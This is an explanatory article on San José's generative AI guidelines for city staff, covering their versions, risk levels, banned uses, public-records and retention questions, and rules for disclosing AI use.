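# San José's 2023 Generative AI Guidelines for City Employees

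## What the guidelines are, whom they bind and which uses they allow

San José's Generative AI Guidelines are rules for city employees and others working for the city who use tools such as ChatGPT on city business. The Information Technology Department of San José, in California's Silicon Valley, first released them on 20 July 2023 and revised them in September 2023 and April 2025. They drew notice mainly for warning staff that the public could ask to see what they typed into a chatbot. San José was one of the first major American cities to give this warning, according to Governing's *San Jose Warns Employees ChatGPT Use Is Public Record*.

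Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or other content in response to a request. The request, called the prompt, may be a typed question, a pasted document, a picture or a voice recording, and whatever the tool returns is the output. The September 2023 version of the City of San José's *Generative AI Guidelines* (2023) excludes algorithms that a person defines directly, such as a spreadsheet that an employee built to calculate taxes. Its rule of thumb for doubtful cases is that a system is probably AI if you could not write down its whole algorithm, because the mathematics is too hard or the job would take years. This test would also include a camera system that reads number plates and generates nothing, so a user still has to check whether the tool creates content. Tools inside other software count too. The September 2023 version names the extension Compose.ai, and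 the April 2025 version of the City of San José's *Generative AI Guidelines* (2025) adds Zoom AI and Copilot.

### Origin and authorship

City staff began trying generative AI before the guidelines existed. An undated city handout, *ChatGPT for City work*, gave employees the sign-up address for ChatGPT and some prompts to try, including one for a "cute, exciting" email about a soup and salad sale on Wednesday, March 29. March 29 fell on a Wednesday in 2023, so the handout is probably about four months older than the guidelines. Its instructions to fact-check answers, enter no personal information and keep unpublished procurement documents out of ChatGPT also appear in the guidelines. By July, Deputy City Manager Rob Lloyd had heard of staff trying AI on policies, job postings and sections of memos, though he told Governing that there were "no documented examples, yet".

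The city wanted a middle course between banning the tools, as many organisations had, and letting people use them without restriction, as others did. San José Spotlight (2023) reported that Maine's state executive branch had banned them. Albert Gehami, San José's digital privacy officer, told the paper that ignoring something so pervasive was not really an option. In Government Technology's *San Jose Releases Generative AI Guidelines, Looks to Learn*, Khaled Tawfik, the chief information officer and head of the department, argued that governments had missed their chance to give staff early guidance on social media, and that advice on AI now would be better than correction later.

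Tawfik also said the city began with guidelines rather than a formal policy because a policy written before the city understood the technology might be restrictive and less effective. He hoped to have a policy by the end of 2023 but said the date could slip, and it slipped by about six months.

Gehami helped oversee the rollout and did much of the public explaining. He drew on the city's Digital Privacy Advisory Taskforce, which, according to StateScoop's *San Jose, Calif., publishes generative AI guidelines*, included people from the American Civil Liberties Union, universities such as Stanford and Cornell, and Los Angeles County. The city describes the taskforce as external, which is mostly right. The agenda of the City of San José's *Digital Privacy Advisory Taskforce Meeting* (2023), held that October, lists ten members, three of them city officials, including Tawfik and Lloyd. The taskforce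 only advises. Under the City of San José's *AI Handbook* (2024), a manual on how the city buys and oversees AI, the privacy officer writes AI policy and guidance and the chief information officer approves the policies.

### Was San José among the first?

Cities Today called San José a frontrunner alongside Boston and Seattle. The dates support that, with San José third of the three. Loter (2023), in *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, set interim rules for Seattle on 18 April 2023 as the city's interim chief technology officer. Garces (2023), in *City of Boston Interim Guidelines for Using Generative AI*, followed for Boston on 18 May. San José's first version came two months after that. (A legal digest, Practical Law's *State and Local Government Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use Policies* (2024), puts Boston's guidelines in March, but Boston's own document carries the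 May date.)

The council of a fourth city, Tempe, Arizona, approved an Ethical AI Policy on 15 June, according to the City of Tempe's *Tempe to pursue AI technologies ethically, equitably* (2023). The policy covers all kinds of AI, including generative AI, so whether San José came third or fourth depends on whether a general AI policy counts. The National League of Cities' *The Ethics and Governance of Generative AI* (2023) compared municipal guidance that October, using these same four cities as its examples.

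San José left more to the employee than Seattle did. A Seattle employee who wanted an account with a generative AI service had to file a purchase request, describe the intended use and get departmental approval, even if the service was free. In San José an employee could start at once, unless a manager or department required otherwise, and report the use afterwards. Boston's approach was closer to San José's, as it had encouraged staff to "experiment responsibly" (Wray, 2023, *San Jose’s generative AI guidelines include public records reminder*).

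Both of the earlier cities have since moved from interim guidelines to policies. Boston used what it learned from its guidelines to write a formal policy on generative AI. Seattle merged its guidelines into a general AI policy, which the City of Seattle's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) Program* describes. San José also added a general policy but kept its guidelines as a separate document under it.

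### The three versions

The July 2023 version was 23 pages long and opened with five baseline rules. Users had to treat what they entered as open to public records requests, check the output, cite and record their use of AI, keep a separate account for city work, and return to the document every quarter. The September 2023 version had seven rules. Users also had to ask about additional rules in their own departments and were encouraged to join the city's working groups. The revision added new sections on copyright, ownership of generated content, and the terms and conditions of AI services.

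The number of rules reached ten in April 2025, partly because the city split citing and recording into separate rules. It also added a rule on limiting the environmental impact of AI use (by writing fewer prompts, requesting shorter outputs and using a search engine for general questions) and another on attending training.

The rules in both later versions are based on six principles: privacy, accuracy, transparency, equity, accountability and being beneficial. Some had blunter names in July 2023. Practical Law's summary, which describes the guidelines as they stood two days before the September revision, lists "privacy first" and "human owned" where the city now has privacy and accountability.

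As of December 2026, the April 2025 revision appears to be the latest public version. It came nineteen months after the previous version, and at least as much time has passed since. Parts of the text were already out of date when the city issued it. The accuracy principle, for example, still gives 2021 as a possible cutoff date for ChatGPT's information. Users must consult the document quarterly because, in the city's words, guidance "will change with the technology", but so far the guidance has changed much more slowly than the technology.

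### Whom the guidelines bind, and how firmly

The guidelines cover any staff member, contractor, volunteer or other person performing a role for the city, and the April 2025 definitions also mention interns and fellows. A consultant has to follow them when drafting a report for San José, but not when working for another client. They apply to city work on any device, including an employee's private laptop at home.

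The guidelines are unclear about private use on city equipment. In April 2025 the City of San José extended the baseline rules on the opening page to anyone "using City resources", but the scope section still exempts use for personal purposes. If an employee plans a holiday with ChatGPT on a city laptop, the rules apply according to the opening page but not according to the scope section. The scope section is more specific and probably the better guide, but an employee would be wise to ask.

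The guidelines use "must" and "shall" throughout, although their title suggests advice. The September 2023 version has no penalty clause. Seattle's interim policy had one from the start, in which Loter warned that non-compliance could lead to disciplinary action, up to the loss of a job or a vendor contract.

San José added penalties later, in its citywide *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2024), numbered 1.7.12. Tawfik and City Manager Jennifer Maguire signed the policy on 28 June 2024, and it took effect that day. Violations, including failure to comply with the AI Handbook, may lead to discipline up to termination. A third party that breaks the rules while operating an AI system for the city may face a claim for breach of contract or damages.

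The enforcement clause less clearly covers someone who breaks only the guidelines, because it mentions the policy and the handbook but not the guidelines. However, on the handbook's last page the City of San José wrote that it follows the guidelines, and in April 2025 it added to the guidelines that the AI Policy governs them. Together, these passages give the city a fair basis for disciplining an employee who, for example, pasted confidential records into a public chatbot. The basis is weaker for a small lapse, such as a missing citation, because the handbook gives the guidelines only two short paragraphs and calls them guidance.

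The policy also has its own prohibitions, which apply to AI systems generally. The city may not use AI for real-time and covert biometric identification, for reading emotions from faces and body movements, for social scoring or for manipulating people's behaviour. It also may not let a system make fully automated decisions that substantially affect someone's rights or safety without meaningful human oversight. Staff who learn that an AI system has caused harm must report it within 24 hours to their supervisor, the privacy officer and the Office of Employee Relations.

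### How the city classes tasks

Two kinds of risk, each with three levels, determine what an employee may do with generative AI. The first concerns the information entered into the tool. The second, "risk of adverse impact", is the potential harm of using the output for a decision, task or service. The city asks users to consider whether that harm would be greater for people of a certain race, age, gender identity or disability. In April 2025, the city moved every label for task risk down one level to match the AI Handbook, but kept the descriptions of the levels the same.

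| Kind of task | Label in September 2023 | Label in April 2025 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal messages, internal documentation, ideas | Mid-risk | Low-risk | An email asking software developers how long a housing database will take |
| Official documents and public messages | High-risk | Mid-risk | A memo to the City Council |
| Tasks that spread false statements, deny people due process, or create substantial legal or security risk | Prohibited | High-risk, "prohibited unless approved by ITD" (the IT department) | Evaluating job applicants |

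The council memo shows what the city expects of employees for uses at the middle level. The employee first describes the project to ChatGPT using only public details, then requests a draft with named sections and key points. The employee adds anything not yet public by hand afterwards, checks the facts, matches the tone to other city documents (San José writes "resident", not "citizen") and cites a verifiable source for every figure. The city also expects staff to have done the underlying research themselves.

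Job postings belong to the same level, partly because the wording of the requirements can affect who applies. Users must check for gendered titles and for adjectives such as "aggressive" or "nurturing". Employees may use AI to draft a job posting, but not to evaluate applicants.

The middle level is very broad. It covers both a light-hearted post reminding families about Walk and Roll to School day and a memo on the unequal spread of trees between neighbourhoods, simply because both are public. The city partly makes up for this by asking for special care where a task may affect groups differently, which leaves much to the employee's judgement.

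### The four prohibited uses and what became of them

In 2023 the city prohibited four uses outright and gave its reasons for each.

The first ban was on programming and was aimed at code in live use. AI-generated code might be outdated, subject to copyright or open to known vulnerabilities, or might rely on other code that no longer works. It also carries no date, unlike an answer on a programming forum. Staff could still ask AI for help with syntax, sketch a solution in pseudo-code (plain-language steps that no computer runs) and test projects away from live systems.

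The second was evaluations and decisions, which covered job applicants, existing employees and vendors' proposals. The city cited scandals over biased screening of applicants and warned that AI-based evaluation could provoke public protest. Its more basic objection was that generative AI has no reasoning behind its output and so "cannot justify a decision". It also ruled out using the tools to decide matters such as bail, criminal convictions, health plans or school admissions.

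Translation was on the list for a different reason. In September 2023, the City of San José considered ChatGPT and similar models "not yet demonstrably better" than a tool built for translation, and said it should evaluate them first. It did not argue that machine translation was too dangerous, and it allowed staff to use Google Translate.

The fourth banned use was synthetic voice and other audio. Replicating a person's voice in a city recording would undermine the trust of staff and residents, and might bring legal trouble. The ban also covered artificial narrators that imitate nobody, to which this reason does not apply.

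In April 2025 the city lifted the first and third bans. Staff may now use AI to write, edit and fix code if they review and test the result in a development environment before using it with real data or systems. The guidelines still caution that AI-generated code may be outdated or vulnerable. The city now accepts that large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, translate better than the previous generation of tools, and it has built its own translation assistant with help from partners in the GovAI Coalition, a group of public agencies. A fluent speaker of both languages should confirm a translation whenever possible. If nobody has, the document must carry a warning about possible errors, written in the language of the translation.

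Using AI for evaluations and audio remains prohibited unless the IT department approves an exception, which a department requests through an AI review form. This rule is looser than the flat ban of 2023, though the reasons are almost unchanged. Treating these uses differently from code and translation makes sense because testing can catch bad code and a fluent speaker can catch a bad translation, but no comparable check would give a rejected applicant the reasons that the tool lacks. For example, a person must score competing proposals, but the employee doing so may use AI to flag key words in a document that is already public and, since April 2025, to turn their own notes on an evaluation into full sentences.

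The relabelling is confusing in places because the city changed the headings but not all of the text under them. Presentation slides are now listed under mid-risk, but their entry still calls them "automatically high risk". The entries for memos, procurement documents, social media posts and job postings have the same problem. Read literally, these entries would require employees to get the IT department's permission even to make a slide deck. The change log also says that coding moved to the "high-risk" group, but the appendix lists it under mid-risk. In all these cases, it is sensible to go by the heading.

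In both 2023 and 2025, the city's general rule is that tasks that can alter someone's rights, freedoms or access to services are "at least high risk" and need thorough review. Under the old labels, an employee could use AI to draft a letter about eligibility for a housing programme, as long as colleagues reviewed it closely. "High risk" now means prohibited without approval, so the employee cannot tell from the text whether close review is enough or the use needs approval.

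## What employees may enter, and what becomes a public record

In September 2023, the City of San José told users to keep anything the public should not see out of chatbots, including personal data and confidential material. In the July 2023 version, the city told staff to presume that anything they submitted "could end up on the front page of a newspaper", Governing reported.

Other passages are stricter. The privacy principle limits employees to information that is "ready for public disclosure", and any document they paste in for a summary should already be public. They must therefore keep the requirements for an upcoming tender out of prompts until the city publishes them, even if the requirements are not very sensitive.

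The rule also applies to emails, so an employee who wants help with a reply must not paste in the thread. The sender wrote to selected people, and the contents may be confidential. Government Technology reported that the department advised staff to ask the AI tool for a generic message and personalise it afterwards, much as they do with council memos.

### Three reasons for the rule

The city gives three reasons for its rule on what employees may enter: the public may request the information, the AI company may view and use it, and a data breach may expose it. These reasons support different parts of the rule.

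Prompts about city work are generally public records, but the public records reason wrongly assumes that the public can therefore read them. California's Public Records Act has exemptions for records such as personnel and medical files, legally privileged material and some preliminary drafts, and an agency can black out the exempt passages and release the rest. If an employee typed a resident's medical history into ChatGPT and a reporter requested the conversation, the city could withhold the medical history. The public can also request city emails and case files, but that isn't considered a reason for staff to keep confidential information out of them.

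According to Wray, the July 2023 guidelines treated whatever staff entered as "released to the public" because people at the AI company could view it. If that were right, the city could hardly claim later that the text was exempt from disclosure. But the same argument would apply to any outside firm whose staff can open the city's files. The September 2023 version of the guidelines no longer contains the argument.

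Public-records rules do support caution about entering embarrassing material. Under the City of San José's *Public Records Policy and Protocol* (2004), revised in June 2023, the city weighs the public's interest in release against the public's interest in secrecy, and gives little weight to its own interest in secrecy. A flippant prompt about a neighbourhood is therefore not exempt just because it would look bad. The "deliberative process privilege", which lets decision makers discuss policy with their advisers without fear of publicity, might protect some conversations. But it generally doesn't protect facts, and it is far from clear that a chatbot counts as an adviser.

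Confidential information should be kept out of prompts more because the AI company can use it than because the public might request it. The city warns that many AI companies keep the right to use prompts and outputs commercially, for instance to train their models or in marketing campaigns. An exemption from the Public Records Act doesn't prevent this, because the company already has the text. The size of the risk depends on the company's terms and the user's settings.

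The city also cites a March 2023 ChatGPT breach as a reason not to enter confidential information. Hackers can break into city systems too, so this reason holds only if a public chatbot account is less secure than the places where staff normally keep such data. The city evidently thought it was. It wrote in the appendix that, until it had private applications with higher security, everything exchanged with generative AI had "a reasonable risk of being compromised". This fits the city's email policy, *Use of E-Mail, Internet Services, and Other Electronic Media* (1997, most recently revised in September 2025), which calls for encryption when staff send confidential information to outside email accounts.

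The guidelines therefore ban entering confidential information mainly because the AI company may use it and a breach could expose it. The possibility that prompts become public records, which drew most of the press attention, is mostly a reason for staff to write prompts they would not mind seeing published.

### Levels of information

The city sorts information into three levels by how much harm it would cause if it reached the wrong people. In April 2025, the city moved the labels down one level, as it did for tasks.

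| Information | Label in September 2023 | Label in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| General content that identifies nobody and is not confidential, such as a simple email reply | Mid-risk | Low-risk |
| Personal data (full name, birth date, email address) and confidential business information | High-risk | Mid-risk |
| Highly sensitive data (credit card, bank account and social security numbers) | Prohibited | High-risk |

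In 2023 staff could enter only general content, not the two higher levels of information. Entering personal or confidential business data would require a private application with security measures approved by the city's Cybersecurity Office. For bank details and similar data, the city asked for "rigorous security measures and compliance standards" before any processing.

The relabelling left a mistake in the text. In 2023, the paragraph on personal data ended by forbidding staff to enter "high-risk information" until a private application was ready. The City of San José kept that sentence in April 2025, although personal data had become mid-risk. Read literally, the sentence now bans only the most sensitive data, not the names and birth dates it was written for. The opening rule still keeps personal data out of public accounts, so the new label does not permit employees to enter it there.

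### The exception for city-issued tools

In January 2025 the city began issuing licences for ChatGPT Teams, OpenAI's subscription for organisations. Tawfik had told Government Technology in 2023 that he hoped for a private tool trained for government use, ideally for city government. ChatGPT Teams was a commercial product, but the city could manage it itself. The April 2025 guidelines therefore lift the entry rule for staff who use a city-issued tool.

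The guidelines state the exception in three different ways. The opening rule requires only that the employee use a city-issued tool. The section on public records requires both a city tool and approval from the IT department, while the section on mid-risk tasks requires either one. An employee with a licence for a city tool but no separate approval satisfies two of the three wordings. The change log uses the strictest wording, which suggests that the city meant to require both, though the city may regard the licence as approval.

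The exception makes sense for two of the city's three reasons. A contract can restrict what the company does with the data, and the city can choose a service with better security. Neither changes a conversation's status under the Public Records Act, so the city would have had no grounds for an exception if the Act had been the reason for keeping confidential data out.

At the end of the same document, however, the city still tells staff, "Never submit personal or confidential information into a Generative AI," without repeating the exception for its own tools. The September 2023 version ends with the same sentence, so it is probably a leftover. The exception is newer and more specific, and the change log shows that the city added it on purpose, so it is the better guide.

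The guidelines are less clear about whether the exception covers the most sensitive data. In the section on mid-risk tasks, the city states the exception and then lists what users may not enter without it, including city bank account information, health information about individuals and law enforcement investigations. This implies that an employee with a city tool may enter all of them. But the list also includes content that could spread discrimination or harassment, which the city can hardly have meant to allow in its own tool. Employees who want to enter bank details or health records should ask the privacy office first.

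### When a chat is a public record

The city has softened its warning about public records since the first version. In July 2023 it told staff that "all information you enter is subject to" a public records request. Gehami told Governing that the city presumed all interactions with generative AI to be open to requests, but said the technology and the law might change. In September 2023 the city changed "is subject to" to "could be subject to", which is closer to the law, and clarified that the warning covers outputs as well as prompts.

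The Public Records Act defines a public record as "any writing containing information relating to the conduct of the public's business" that a state or local agency has prepared, owned, used or retained. The record's physical form doesn't matter, and "writing" includes almost any way of recording words, pictures or sounds. A saved prompt about city work fits this definition because an employee prepared it. The output also fits if the employee uses or keeps it, since the law covers material that people outside the agency wrote.

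The link to public business must be substantive. Justice Corrigan (2017), in *City of San Jose v. Superior Court of Santa Clara Cnty*, gave the example of an employee who emails a spouse to complain that a coworker is an idiot. That email would probably not be a public record, but an email to a superior about the coworker's mismanagement of a project might be. By the same reasoning, an employee who complains to ChatGPT about a colleague has probably not created a public record, while one who asks it to draft a formal complaint about the colleague's work may have. Courts also consider a writing's purpose, its audience and whether the employee was acting within the job. Audience is hard to assess for a chatbot conversation, because no other person may ever read it.

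That case, which San José lost, also explains why using a personal account does not stop a message from being a public record. In June 2009, Ted Smith asked the city for 32 categories of records about downtown redevelopment, including emails and text messages on the private devices of the mayor, two council members and their staffs. The city released messages from its own accounts and phone numbers but not from personal accounts. It argued that a message was a public record only if the agency as a whole could access it. The trial court ruled for Smith, but the Court of Appeal ruled for the city.

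All seven justices of the California Supreme Court sided with Smith. Corrigan reasoned that an agency can act only through its people, so what an employee writes about agency business counts as prepared by the agency, whichever account the employee uses. Otherwise officials could hide their most sensitive discussions "simply by clicking into a different email account". The court ruled only on emails and similar messages, years before ChatGPT existed, but its reasoning doesn't depend on the kind of service. The city accepts this in the guidelines, warning that work on personal devices or accounts may still be open to search and disclosure.

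The AI company stores the conversation, which further complicates disclosure. Corrigan noted that courts generally require an agency to disclose records in its "constructive possession", meaning records it has the right to control even if someone else holds them. One city did not have to produce files held by subconsultants over whom it had no contractual control, while another had to produce a consultant's survey records because its contract gave it ownership of them. Chats in a city-issued tool seem closer to the survey records, if the contract gives the city similar rights. If an employee used a public account, they can normally open the conversation, and the city can ask them to.

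### Separate work accounts

Staff who use generative AI for city work must have an account for that purpose under a city email address and may not use that account for anything personal. Since April 2025, this has applied only to staff without a city-provided account. The password must differ from the one for the employee's city devices, so that a hacker who steals it from the AI company cannot use it to log into a city laptop.

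Keeping work chats in a separate account makes them easier to find and leaves the employee much less to sort through, but since the 2017 case, a conversation can be a public record whichever account it's in. Corrigan wrote that an agency may reasonably rely on employees to search their own accounts, and endorsed a Washington State procedure in which an employee who withholds something as personal explains why in a sworn statement. San José's records policy likewise requires staff to search their personal accounts and devices when the city receives a records request.

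The guidelines also allow a team to share an account, and give the Digital Privacy Office's email address as an example. This seems to conflict with the city's email policy, which forbids employees to share their passwords "under any circumstance". If the city has no agreement with the AI company, as with ChatGPT in September 2023, the employee who accepts the terms is responsible for complying with them.

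### Requests for chatbot logs

When the guidelines appeared, the warning about records requests was mostly a prediction. Michael Morisy, co-founder of MuckRock, a website that helps people file such requests, told Governing in July 2023 that a few users had asked agencies for AI-related documents but nobody had yet received ChatGPT logs. David Snyder, who leads the First Amendment Coalition, a California group that campaigns for open government, had not come across any such requests but expected them to increase.

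### How long the city must keep a chat

The Public Records Act requires an agency to hand over records it has but doesn't prevent it from destroying them, as the First Amendment Coalition's *Destruction of public records* explains. Section 34090 of California's Government Code limits what cities may destroy. The current text, in Public.Law's *Government Code section 34090*, does not allow a department to destroy records less than two years old. To destroy older records, the department needs a city council resolution and the city attorney's written consent.

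Both later versions of the guidelines require "retained conversations" about city work to comply with the city's retention policies. This rule is nearly circular because it doesn't tell employees which conversations to retain. The guidelines also set no retention period for chats. If every chat were a record under section 34090, the city would have to keep each one for at least two years, but "record" seems to have a narrower meaning there than in the Public Records Act.

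The state attorney general's office concluded in *Opinion No. 80-908* (Deukmejian, Winkler and Milam, 1981) that the two-year minimum applied to tapes of calls to the police. Departments made the tapes to have a record of accident reports and response times, so their purpose was to preserve information for future reference. The office had earlier found that the minimum did not apply to a city clerk's tapes of council meetings, which only helped the clerk write the minutes.

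Many chats resemble the clerk's tapes. If an employee uses ChatGPT to improve the wording of a memo, the memo is the record and the chat was a step towards it. If a chat holds the only account of how the employee arrived at a figure, it is closer to the police tapes. The opinion is advisory and much older than chatbots, so this comparison is only a guide.

Under San José's policy on drafts, notes and drafts related to a proposal are open to requests once the proposal is public, if they still exist and no exemption applies. Staff need not keep drafts they would not otherwise keep. An employee may therefore be free to delete a chat, but have to hand it over if a request arrives while it still exists.

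San José's *Records Retention Schedule* sets retention periods for categories of records in each department, so how long the city keeps a chat depends mainly on what it is about. The city's email policy also has guidelines for automatic deletion from each system: two years for Outlook email and Zoom's AI meeting notes, and three days for Teams chat (Microsoft's messaging service, not ChatGPT Teams). The list doesn't include ChatGPT. The city handles the two closest comparisons differently, keeping Zoom's AI notes for two years but treating Teams messages as disposable unless they belong to a category in the schedule. Until the city adds a line for chatbots, the safest course is to save any chat with lasting value to the city's own files.

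### The opt-out setting

One instruction in the September 2023 version may have worked against records retention. The city told staff to opt out of data collection whenever possible, which in ChatGPT meant switching off a setting called "chat history and training". It explained that once a user opts out, the system "will not keep the data you provide".

If that explanation was correct, staff who followed the advice left no copy with the company, and perhaps none anywhere. Yet the same document told them to open a work account "to ensure proper retention of public records". The conflict was less serious if OpenAI kept such chats for a while, but an employee who could no longer see a conversation still could not easily produce it for a records request. Staff could follow both instructions only by saving a copy elsewhere, for instance by uploading it with the city's usage reporting form.

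In April 2025 the city named a different setting, "Improve the model for everyone". Going by its name, it controls only training, so an employee could switch it off and still keep the conversation. That would remove the conflict, but the city left the old explanation in place. Staff who read it may believe that opting out prevents the company from keeping their chats, which is a risky assumption for both privacy and finding records later.

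### An example: summarising a resident's complaint

Suppose a resident writes to the city about rubbish piling up on a neighbour's property and gives a name and home address. An employee wants a short summary for a supervisor.

The employee may not paste the letter into a public ChatGPT account, because the name and address are personal data. Removing them may not be enough, as a remark such as "I live directly opposite" could still identify the writer. In code enforcement cases, which deal with breaches of local property rules, the city's records policy makes the property's address and the substance of the complaint public but keeps the complainant's identity confidential unless that person agrees to its release. It also closes the investigative file to the public until the case is over. Even a carefully edited letter might therefore fail the test that a document for summary should already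 be public. A one-page letter is easier to summarize by hand.

If the employee pastes in the whole letter anyway, the chat becomes a public record with confidential details in it. The city would have to remove the resident's name before releasing the chat, but the AI company would already have the full text.

In a city-issued tool, the employee may paste in the letter under the April 2025 exception if the IT department has approved the use or counts the licence as approval. Leaving out the name and home address would still be sensible, since the summary doesn't need them. This chat is a public record too, and the city would have to redact anything that identifies the resident before releasing it.

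How long to keep a chat depends on the department and on whether the chat belongs to a complaint file. For the Fire Department, for example, the *City of San Jose Records Retention Schedule* sets two years for service complaints and the department's responses, including emails and complaint logs. A chat that an employee saved in such a file would presumably be kept for the same period.

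## Telling the public and the city that AI was used

An employee who uses generative AI for city work may have to disclose it to readers of the result, which the guidelines call "citing". They may also have to report it to the IT department, which collects reports on how staff use the tools. The guidelines call this "recording". Until April 2025 a single rule covered both duties, but an employee can have one duty without the other. For example, someone who asks ChatGPT about a public document for the first time should report it to the IT department, but has nothing to disclose to readers unless they later quote the answer.

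### When text needs a citation

In September 2023 the City of San José required a citation when "a substantial portion" of the final content came from generative AI. It left the definition of "substantial" to later discussions in its working groups. It also didn't say whether to count words or ideas, so an employee who took a detailed outline from ChatGPT but wrote every sentence personally could have argued for or against citing it.

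The city never defined the phrase and dropped it in April 2025. Text now needs a citation if AI generated all of it, or if it reads more like AI than like the city. The city adds that the second condition will typically not apply to text that staff have edited before release, "as it should be". Its example of text that needs a citation is a social media post that keeps ChatGPT's wording, emojis and style almost exactly.

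The new test is easier to apply, but it depends on how a text sounds rather than how much the AI contributed. An employee can take a document's whole argument from ChatGPT, reword it in the city's style and disclose nothing. Employees also have to judge the tone of their own text, which is hard after an hour of editing it. And if the city gets the tool Tawfik hoped for, trained on government writing, its drafts will already be in the city's style. Fewer texts would then need a citation, even though AI had written just as much of them.

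The 2023 version required citations to include the name of the AI system and confirmation that someone had checked the facts. The city's sample begins "This document was drafted with support from ChatGPT" and then says that city staff edited and fact-checked the content. The citation could go in a header, footer, footnote or endnote.

In 2025 the city replaced this list with two sample texts. One is for text that staff could review, and it resembles the old sample but doesn't name the tool. The other is for text that nobody could review, such as a public chatbot's answers, and it warns readers that the text may contain errors and shouldn't be used as an official source. Leaving out the tool's name probably makes little difference to most readers, though the name would help anyone who wanted to request the chat as a public record.

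### Labels on images and video

The rule for images and video is stricter and has hardly changed. Staff must disclose any AI used to create them, even if they edited the result substantially. The label must be inside the image, and in every frame of a video, so that nobody can remove it without cropping or editing. In the city's example, an employee generates a drawing of falcons on a skyscraper and adds a text box naming DALL-E 2, an image generator. The employee also discloses the use of AI in the image's alt text, which screen readers read aloud to blind users.

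The city's reason is that images are easily separated from their context. A news site could copy an image from a city report without its footnote and present it as a photograph. Editing an image does not remove the duty to disclose AI use, because an edited fake can mislead people as easily as an unedited one.

Staff may use generated images only as illustrations, and must label them even when nobody is likely to mistake them for photographs. For example, they can generate a giraffe in a suit and tie for a presentation, but if they want a picture of the mayor at City Hall, they must find a real one rather than label a generated one.

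In April 2025 the city added audio to the opening rule on citing AI but did not explain how to label a recording. Staff need the IT department's approval to generate audio, so they can ask about the label when they request it.

### Four cases

| Case | September 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Heavily edited council memo | Citation only if a "substantial portion" still came from AI | Normally no citation |
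| Machine translation that nobody has checked | Generative AI not allowed for this task | Warning at the start, in the language of the translation |
| Automatic transcript | Citation, including a confirmation of fact-checking | Warning that the text may contain errors |
| Internal email | Citation at the end | Probably none, though the city's example still has one |

Suppose ChatGPT drafts a council memo, and an employee then replaces most of the sentences and adds research. The 2023 version did not make clear whether the employee had to cite ChatGPT, and its step-by-step example told staff to do so only "if required". Under the 2025 version, the employee need not cite it as long as the memo now sounds like the city. Council members may then vote on a memo without knowing that AI helped write it. They lose fairly little, because the employee is still responsible for every statement and must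 give a source for each fact.

The 2025 version clearly improves the rules on translation. In 2023, staff could use Google Translate, but the citation rule covered only generative AI, so a resident could probably have received an unchecked translation without a warning. Unverified AI translations must now carry a warning. If no fluent speaker is available, the employee can ask ChatGPT in a new chat to translate the text back into English, but the city calls this "suboptimal". The translation probably still needs a warning, since the employee can't read it.

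The 2023 rule didn't work well for automatic transcripts. They needed a citation because all of the text comes from AI, but the citation had to confirm a fact-check that nobody had done. The new sample warning solves this problem. Meeting minutes are harder to classify. The City of San José's *AI Upskilling Program* (2025), a set of staff training slides, describes Commission Companion, a tool city staff built to create minutes automatically. The minutes need a citation if the city publishes them exactly as the tool wrote them, but not if a clerk has corrected them and they read like any other minutes.

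The 2025 version contradicts itself on internal email. In the city's example, an employee asks software developers about a housing database and adds a note that ChatGPT drafted some of the message and the sender checked it, then repeats the note when answering a follow-up question. But the employee edits the draft, so the general rule would not normally require a citation. An example about writing instructions for the city's intranet has the same problem. Both examples date from 2023, and the city probably overlooked them when it changed the rule. The general rule is the better guide, particularly because the city now justifies citations by residents' trust, and these messages are not meant for residents.

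A cautious employee might add the note anyway, since it takes only a few seconds, but research suggests the note could make colleagues trust the sender less.

### Does disclosure build trust?

The April 2025 version presents citing AI use as a way to build trust between the city and its residents, and one training slide describes it as a matter of trust that information "comes from us, not a computer". Most of the experimental evidence, however, suggests that disclosing AI use lowers trust.

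Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, and disclosing AI use reduced trust in every one. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports three of the results. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20% less. Participants who often used AI themselves reacted the same way.

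The experiments in *The transparency dilemma* (2025) also tested softer wording, such as saying that AI had only proofread the text or that a person had reviewed the output, but trust still fell. This matters for San José because its sample citation relies on the same reassurance, that staff have checked the facts. Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory.

Schilke and Reimann later tested a case similar to the internal email. In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), they asked 94 people to imagine working at a warehouse company and showed them a dismissal notice that the managing director had sent to a coworker. One group saw that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT, while the other saw only a loading wheel. Average trust in the director was 2.38 in the first group and 2.81 in the second, a little under half a standard deviation apart.

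The data fit the explanation that people found using AI unusual, which made the director seem less committed to the job and less authentic. In a separate set of written interviews about a manager who used ChatGPT in hiring, one person complained that the manager was "taking the easy route". San José's guidelines include a real example of this kind of reaction, the heavy backlash Vanderbilt University faced for using ChatGPT to draft an email about a school shooting. The city advises staff to consider whether AI is appropriate for a message at all.

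These results may not transfer fully to a city. A dismissal notice is personal, and people expect a professor or designer to do the work themselves. Residents may care much less about who wrote a reminder about street sweeping. Schilke and Reimann also expect the loss of trust to shrink as AI use becomes routine, so a result from 2025 may already overstate it.

The form of disclosure might matter too. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod and Cools (2026) showed 40 people news articles with no disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed account of how AI was used. Not every disclosure lowered trust. About two-thirds of the participants preferred the detailed version, and most of those who preferred one line wanted the option of more detail. The study was small and about news, but San José could easily test the idea by including a link to more detail in its one-line citation.

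The risk of being found out is a better argument for disclosure than the claim that it builds trust. In an appendix to both later versions, the city warns that residents can run city documents through AI detectors, and that "finding out on their own" can harm its reputation. The research supports this warning. Schilke told Ober that trust falls even further when someone else exposes the use of AI. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, a study of public health messages, Long et al. (2025) likewise found that the source's trustworthiness suffered substantially when AI use came out afterwards.

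Whether the city keeps more trust by disclosing therefore depends on how likely its AI use is to be discovered. If exposure lowers trust twice as much as disclosure does, disclosing is better for trust only when the chance of exposure is above one half. If exposure lowers it five times as much, a chance above one fifth is enough. For most texts, the chance may well be below one fifth. Long et al. found that readers did not suspect AI in undisclosed text of professional quality, and the city warns that detectors make mistakes and have led teachers to accuse students falsely. A detector can also flag a document that staff wrote themselves, and no disclosure rule prevents that. But a city is easier to expose than a private company, because anyone can request its AI chats as public records.

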